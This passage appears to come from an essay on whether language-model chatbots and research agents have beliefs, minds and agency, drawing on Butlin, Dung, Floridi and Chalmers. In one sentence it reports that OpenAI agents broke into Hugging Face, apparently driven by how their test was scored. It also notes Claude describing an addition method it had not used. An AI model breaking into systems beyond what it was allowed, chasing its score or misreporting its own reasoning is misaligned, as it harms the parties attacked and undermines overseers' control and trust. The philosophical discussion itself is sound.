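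Some failures also have human parallels. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models have given this answer even when the user changed the riddle so that the mother died. But when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason.

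The etiological strategy appeals to how a model came about or how it works. One version says that a mind is superfluous, because the model "just predicts the next token". Grzankowski and colleagues argue that such an argument has to meet two conditions:

1. **Competition.** The explanation without a mind must be incompatible with the explanation that includes one.
2. **Better explanation.** It must also be the better of the two.

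The claim that a model "just predicts the next token" often fails the first condition. Neurons firing can explain why a woman walks to a café without showing that she didn't want coffee. Similarly, predicting the next token doesn't rule out reasoning. One way for a model to correctly complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is to draw the conclusion.

It often fails the second condition too. It is simpler than an explanation that attributes beliefs to the model, because it assumes less, but it would fit anything the model wrote, so it predicts almost nothing about what the model will write next.

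The strategy works better against claims that chatbots are conscious. A model trained on people's descriptions of their feelings will produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything, so its training alone is enough to explain them. This weakens the case of anyone who, like Blake Lemoine, relies on a chatbot's descriptions of its own experiences.

Another version is that a model's history rules out a mind altogether. In 2021 Bender and other colleagues argued that a model's text can't be based on an intent to communicate or any representation of the reader's state of mind, because the training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. This argument works only if such training is necessary for understanding and the model has nothing equivalent. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both steps. They think feedback training, which rewards answers people prefer, may well teach a model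 to represent what people want.

Anderl and colleagues compared the same text presented as a page and as a chat. Their comparison supports a narrower and more successful debunking argument, that the display explains away part of people's feeling that they are dealing with an intelligent being. But it doesn't show whether the chatbot has beliefs, because that depends on what it would write in reply to other questions.

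Grzankowski and colleagues defend a cautious view they call modest inflationism. They treat people's habit of attributing minds to chatbots as evidence that chatbots have minds, though further facts can overturn it, as they do in ELIZA's case. They would accept attributions of undemanding states such as beliefs, but are much more careful about consciousness. On one undemanding account, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a belief is roughly an internal state that represents something and has the effects a belief should have. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku partly fit this account, since they represented Texas and replacing them changed the model's answer. But they were a step in one calculation, which is much less than a lasting belief.

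People's habits may support this view less than its defenders suppose. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study gave language models low ratings for holding beliefs, so apparently few people endorse "ChatGPT believes that…" when asked.

Conversation also provides little evidence for the three tests. We can use the coffee drinker's beliefs to predict where she walks and what she buys, but we can use a chatbot's beliefs about *Middlemarch* to predict only more text. Farrell and colleagues put acting in a changing world first on their list of what models lack. A program that acts gives researchers more behaviour to predict, even if they call it only a quasi-agent, a system that behaves as if it had beliefs and goals, whether or not it has them.

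## Research agents: from answering to acting

A person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look, but a plain chatbot can only write a reply. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) uses this example to explain why we should be careful about saying that chatbots have beliefs. It adds that the need for caution gradually lessens as developers give a system more capabilities, up to a robot with a camera that could go and check.

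In his second reason, Philip L also says that an intelligent system acts on the inferences it draws. Neither Google Search nor the ChatGPT of early 2024 did much of this. A research agent does more, since it takes a request, runs a series of searches on its own and writes a report on what it found.

### One task through the loop

Van Duijn and colleagues describe this kind of agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness builds the prompts, runs the tools, keeps track of the work so far and runs the model in a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing, without a person guiding each step.

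The model still only predicts text. To run a search, it writes a line in an agreed format that names the search tool and gives a query. The harness detects the line, runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model continues. Ordinary search in ChatGPT works in much the same way, but a research agent has a bigger task and repeats this cycle many more times.

Suppose a user asks whether George Eliot based the town of Middlemarch on a real place. An imagined run might go like this:

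1. The model writes a plan. It will find out which towns people have suggested, then look for evidence from Eliot herself.
2. It writes the query "town Middlemarch was based on". The harness sends this to a search engine, which ranks pages as it would for anyone.
3. The model reads the top pages. Several name Coventry, where Eliot lived as a young woman, but they seem to repeat one another, and none gives a source.
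4. It changes the plan. It now searches for Eliot's letters and notebooks, and for scholars who discuss them.
5. One essay argues that she combined several places. The model runs two more searches for replies to this essay and finds nothing new.
6. It writes a report that gives Coventry as the usual answer and explains how strong the evidence is.

The search engine becomes a tool in step 2. It does the same work as before, but the agent types the query and sees the list of links instead of the user. The search engine can't connect the query in step 4 with the missing sources in step 3. That connection exists only in the text the model is working from.

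The model stopped after two fruitless searches, though nobody had given it that rule. On each pass, it writes either another tool request or the final report, and the harness stops when it receives the report. Developers can also set a limit on time or cost.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Real agents can do better because they sometimes notice a mistake and correct it.

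Epoch AI's test with unsolved Erdős problems, which allowed up to 72 hours for each, gives some idea of how long these systems can work and how reliably. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems it solved at least once. That figure overstates its reliability because it leaves out the 63 problems it never solved, but the problems were far harder than most research people ask for. A report about Middlemarch would be easier to produce but harder to check, because no program can verify a judgement about evidence the way Lean verifies a proof.

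### What philosophers require of an agent

We learn very little about a product from its developer's decision to call it an agent. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a Montreal symposium, Facal (2026) notes that AI researchers often use the word without assuming subjective experience or much moral responsibility, and that this seems to conflict with what philosophers mean by it.

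In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks for the minimum requirement for being an agent. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an agent has to learn to respond to something in its environment. A bird might peck at red pellets, find that they taste good, and learn to eat them whenever it sees them. A thermostat also responds to its environment, but its makers built in the connection between cold and heating, so it isn't an agent on this view.

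Butlin thinks Dretske's test is too easy. AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels pictures, learned to respond to pandas with the label "panda", yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. He thinks this is because AlexNet's answers don't affect which picture comes next. A system that learns by reinforcement has to deal with the consequences of its actions, and it can learn to do something now because of what that makes possible later.

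One method, Q-learning, shows how this happens. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much total reward will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it calculates an error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The system then adjusts its old estimate to reduce the error.

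Suppose a program gets a reward of 1 for a good report and 0 for anything else. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and it corrects half of each error. On its first attempt, it happens to look up Eliot's letters and then writes a good report. The error for writing the report is 1, so the estimate for writing after looking up the letters rises to 0.5. On the second attempt, it looks up the letters again. This brings no reward, but it leads to a situation whose estimate is now 0.5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the estimate for looking up the letters rises to 0.225. After enough attempts, the program will look up the letters because doing so leads to a good report, even though that step is never rewarded itself.

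Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and argues that it makes a system an agent. Developers usually train language models with other algorithms, but these also credit early steps for a good final result.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with five dimensions. Goal-directedness means seeking some state in many different situations and maintaining it despite disturbances. A chess program has this to a small degree, and a pocket calculator doesn't have it at all. Autonomy means acting without a prompt and relying more on learning than on built-in design. Efficacy means affecting the world without needing someone else to carry out the act. Planning means choosing steps for the sake of later ones, and a system scores higher the further ahead it can plan. Intentionality is the most demanding because it means acting for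 reasons, which in Dung's account involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons.

On this account, one system can be more of an agent than another in some ways and less in others. Dung treats only goal-directedness as essential to agency, so a robot that moved entirely at random wouldn't be an agent, even if it started by itself and knocked things over.

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) argued that ChatGPT has agency but not intelligence. He wrote that people had "decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". A sea wave also changes things, but he argued that ChatGPT, unlike a wave, can learn to change them differently or better, because reinforcement learning had improved its replies. He denied that it thinks, reasons or understands, citing among other examples its failure to name the only daughter of Laura's mother.

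Floridi's evidence for the lack of intelligence is dated. A mistake about Laura showed a weakness in the ChatGPT of January 2023, but it is little evidence about models that have since settled open problems in mathematics. His more general point, that something can act successfully without understanding anything, is still plausible and fits some ranking systems well. In reply to him, *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* disagrees that such systems lack intelligence but questions whether they are agents, because it counts something as an agent only if things can be "up to" it.

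### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2026) argues that language models are "at least quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if people can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. The test comes from interpretationism, but Chalmers does not conclude from it that the beliefs are real. His terms offer a way to discuss what these systems do without first settling whether they have minds.

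In step 4 of the Middlemarch task, for example, the agent quasi-believes that the pages it has read are unreliable and quasi-desires better evidence. From this description, we can predict that it will open a scholarly essay before a travel blog. Investigators explain agents' behaviour in similar terms. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated by finding out how their test was scored.

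The obvious worry is that quasi-beliefs are too easy to attribute. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that one could say ELIZA quasi-desires to know more about the person typing, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model seems more than a matter of degree. Chalmers can partly answer this, because ELIZA's templates predict its replies better than a desire to know more would. But usefulness for prediction comes in degrees, so this test doesn't draw a sharp line between ELIZA and Claude.

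Language models are also inconsistent. Chalmers replies that a stable core of behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none on some subjects. That seems reasonable, as long as people don't assume that the behaviour is also stable in situations nobody has checked.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories of both. It argues partly that developers design these agents to store information and plans as ordinary sentences, which play roughly the role that beliefs and desires play in everyday explanations of what people do. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines dispositions to act as well as internal representations. A research agent provides more evidence about these dispositions than a plain chatbot because it acts on the information it stores.

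### Four systems compared

The table applies the four accounts to a thermostat, a system that ranks results or videos by clicks, a chatbot without tools and a research agent. Some verdicts are the philosophers' own, such as Butlin's on the thermostat, and the rest come from applying their tests to new cases.

| System | Butlin: has it learned to use the effects of its actions? | Dung: how does it score on the five dimensions? | Floridi: does it act successfully and learn? | Chalmers: does it have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires? |
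|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, its makers fixed its response to cold. | It keeps a room warm and turns on the heating itself, but it doesn't learn or plan. | It acts but can't learn. | Hardly any, because its mechanism predicts just as much. |
| Ranking system tuned to clicks | No if it treats each query separately; yes if it learns to give up a click now for more later. | Strongly goal-directed, but it waits for a user and affects only a screen. | Yes, it improves with feedback. | A few, all about what users will click on. |
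| Plain chatbot | Weakly, because feedback training rewards whole replies. | Slightly goal-directed, but it waits for a prompt and needs a reader to act on its text. | Yes. | Many, but they predict only text. |
| Research agent | Yes, if its training rewarded the results of whole tasks. | It plans and uses tools over many steps, but starts only on request. | Yes, though its inferences suggest some intelligence too. | Many, and they also predict which tools it will use. |

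A thermostat changes the temperature without anybody's help, while a chatbot that recommends turning up the heating depends on its reader to do it. A search engine's crawlers also act more on their own than a chatbot does, since they download pages all day without waiting for a query. So being more of an agent in some respect doesn't make a system more intelligent.

It is hard to say whether the research agent has intentionality in Dung's sense. It writes out reasons for what it does, but these may be inaccurate, as when Claude described a method for adding 36 and 59 that it hadn't used. A plan is somewhat better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model uses the plan's text to predict its next step. Someone could test this by editing the plan and checking whether the searches change.

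### Having an objective is not enough

Engineers optimise ranking systems for a goal, and some of these systems achieve it very effectively. Having a goal therefore doesn't distinguish a research agent from a search engine, though people might think it does.

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook considers a network that recommends videos on a platform such as YouTube and has been trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the time users spend watching. It adapts its choices to each viewer and can plan a sequence of recommendations, so it could show a less tempting video now if that would keep someone watching longer overall. It therefore passes Butlin's test more clearly than a plain chatbot does. A search ranking that only learned which result satisfied most people for each query would not pass.

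Yet people rarely see an agent in a list of recommended videos. Research that Crook cites suggests that people recognise agents by cues such as a body, self-initiated movement, visible pursuit of a goal and persistence over time. The recommender offers little of most of these, since it has no body and stays inactive until someone opens the page. Crook worries that people may therefore not guard against a system whose objective conflicts with their own, as when someone means to go to bed but keeps watching.

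People's impressions of these systems can be wrong in both directions. ELIZA seemed to have a mind when there was almost nothing behind its replies, and the recommender hardly seems to have one despite having a fair amount of agency. So people's failure to see an agent in a search engine or a recommender is weak evidence that there isn't one.

The research agent differs from the recommender in how easily it can take on a new goal and find new means. Dung distinguishes goal-directed control, in which a system chooses actions by predicting and evaluating their outcomes, from habitual control, in which it has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists can tell these apart in animals. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then pair the food with illness so that the rat comes to dislike it. A rat that presses the lever to get the food will press less the next time, while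 a rat that acts from habit will carry on for a while.

If the user interrupts the Middlemarch task to say she wants only evidence from Eliot's lifetime, a capable research agent should skip the modern essays and search for letters and early reviews, without any change to its weights. If a video platform decided to value its users' sleep instead of their viewing time, engineers would normally have to change the reward and retrain the recommender. They could build in adjustable settings, but only for changes they had anticipated. This difference is real and doesn't depend on the display, although it is again a matter of degree. It also depends partly on intelligence, because the agent has to work out how the new instruction affects its plan.

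### Whether a chatbot that only answers is an agent

On Dung's account, a chatbot without tools barely qualifies as an agent. He accepts that a large language model has a minimal goal, because the best way to predict what it will do is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But it lacks even minimal autonomy, because it acts only when prompted, and it lacks efficacy, because its words change nothing until somebody acts on them.

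Butlin's test gives different results for different stages of training. In pretraining, the text comes from existing documents, so the model's predictions don't change the next word. The model gains nothing by steering the text, which puts it in much the same position as AlexNet. Feedback training rewards a whole reply, so the model can learn to write an opening sentence because it leads to a better explanation later, which is a limited kind of instrumental behaviour. If the reward covers only that reply, the model isn't trained to steer the rest of the conversation.

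But people who give advice over the telephone are clearly acting, even though they also produce only words. Dung discusses a more extreme case, people with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only by moving their eyes. He says they lack efficacy but are still agents because they score highly on the other dimensions of agency. A chatbot that answers one question and stops scores much lower on those dimensions. It seems best to call it an agent only in a minimal sense, and to explain that sense.

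A harness can let a chatbot act as well as answer, without changing the model. If a chatbot writes "search for George Eliot's letters" in a chat window, it is only making a suggestion, but inside a harness the same words start a search. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame. One natural choice of frame here is whether to count the harness as part of the system. The model alone only writes text, while the model and harness together act on the world. But the model reasons equally well in both cases.

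Action therefore supports a judgement of intelligence only indirectly. Any program can send a query, so the useful evidence is what a system does after an unexpected result. An agent that reads ten pages naming Coventry, notices that none cites a source and looks for one has made an inference that an observer can check against its next search. An agent that kept sending similar queries would be just as active but look much less intelligent.

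### Whose goals they are

Many philosophers object that the goals in all these cases belong to people. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work within the rigid boundaries of preprogrammed objectives. On this view, the agent is an instrument of the user, who wanted to know about Middlemarch, and of the developers, who wanted a product that does what users ask.

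This describes a thermostat well but is less convincing for the research agent. The user gave the agent one goal and left nearly everything else open. She didn't tell it to distrust pages without sources or to look for Eliot's letters, which she may not have known existed, and the developers didn't write a rule about George Eliot. The agent had to form these smaller goals itself, in response to what it found.

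People also get goals from others. A librarian who spends the afternoon on a reader's question is pursuing the reader's goal, and we still consider the librarian an agent. People didn't choose to evolve hunger, but they are still acting as agents when they look for lunch.

Unlike a research agent, however, the librarian has plans of her own, and if the question bores her, she can hand it to a colleague or look for another job. The agent may refuse a harmful request, but it has no other project it would rather work on. In the terms of Floridi's critic, it is partly up to the agent how to investigate the town, but hardly up to it whether to work on Middlemarch at all.

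Figà-Talamanca makes a related objection in *From AI to Octopi and Back*. Floridi and J. W. Sanders had proposed that an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptive. Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three conditions but aren't agents, because their behaviour makes sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. AI systems might likewise be parts of something larger that includes the people who use them. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, also reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system.

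The tentacle is a good reason not to rely on those three conditions alone, but it is a weaker comparison for a research agent. An agent can take a request from a stranger, work on it for hours while the stranger sleeps, and do the same for someone else the next day. An observer can make sense of the agent's searches from the request and the pages it has read, without knowing anything else about the user. But the observer has to mention the user to explain why anyone wanted the report.

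The objection is strongest on responsibility. If the agent's report libels a living scholar, it makes little sense to blame the agent, though we can sensibly ask what the developers and the user could have done to prevent it. But a system can choose means to an end without being responsible for the result, as a guide dog does when it leads its owner around a hole in the pavement.
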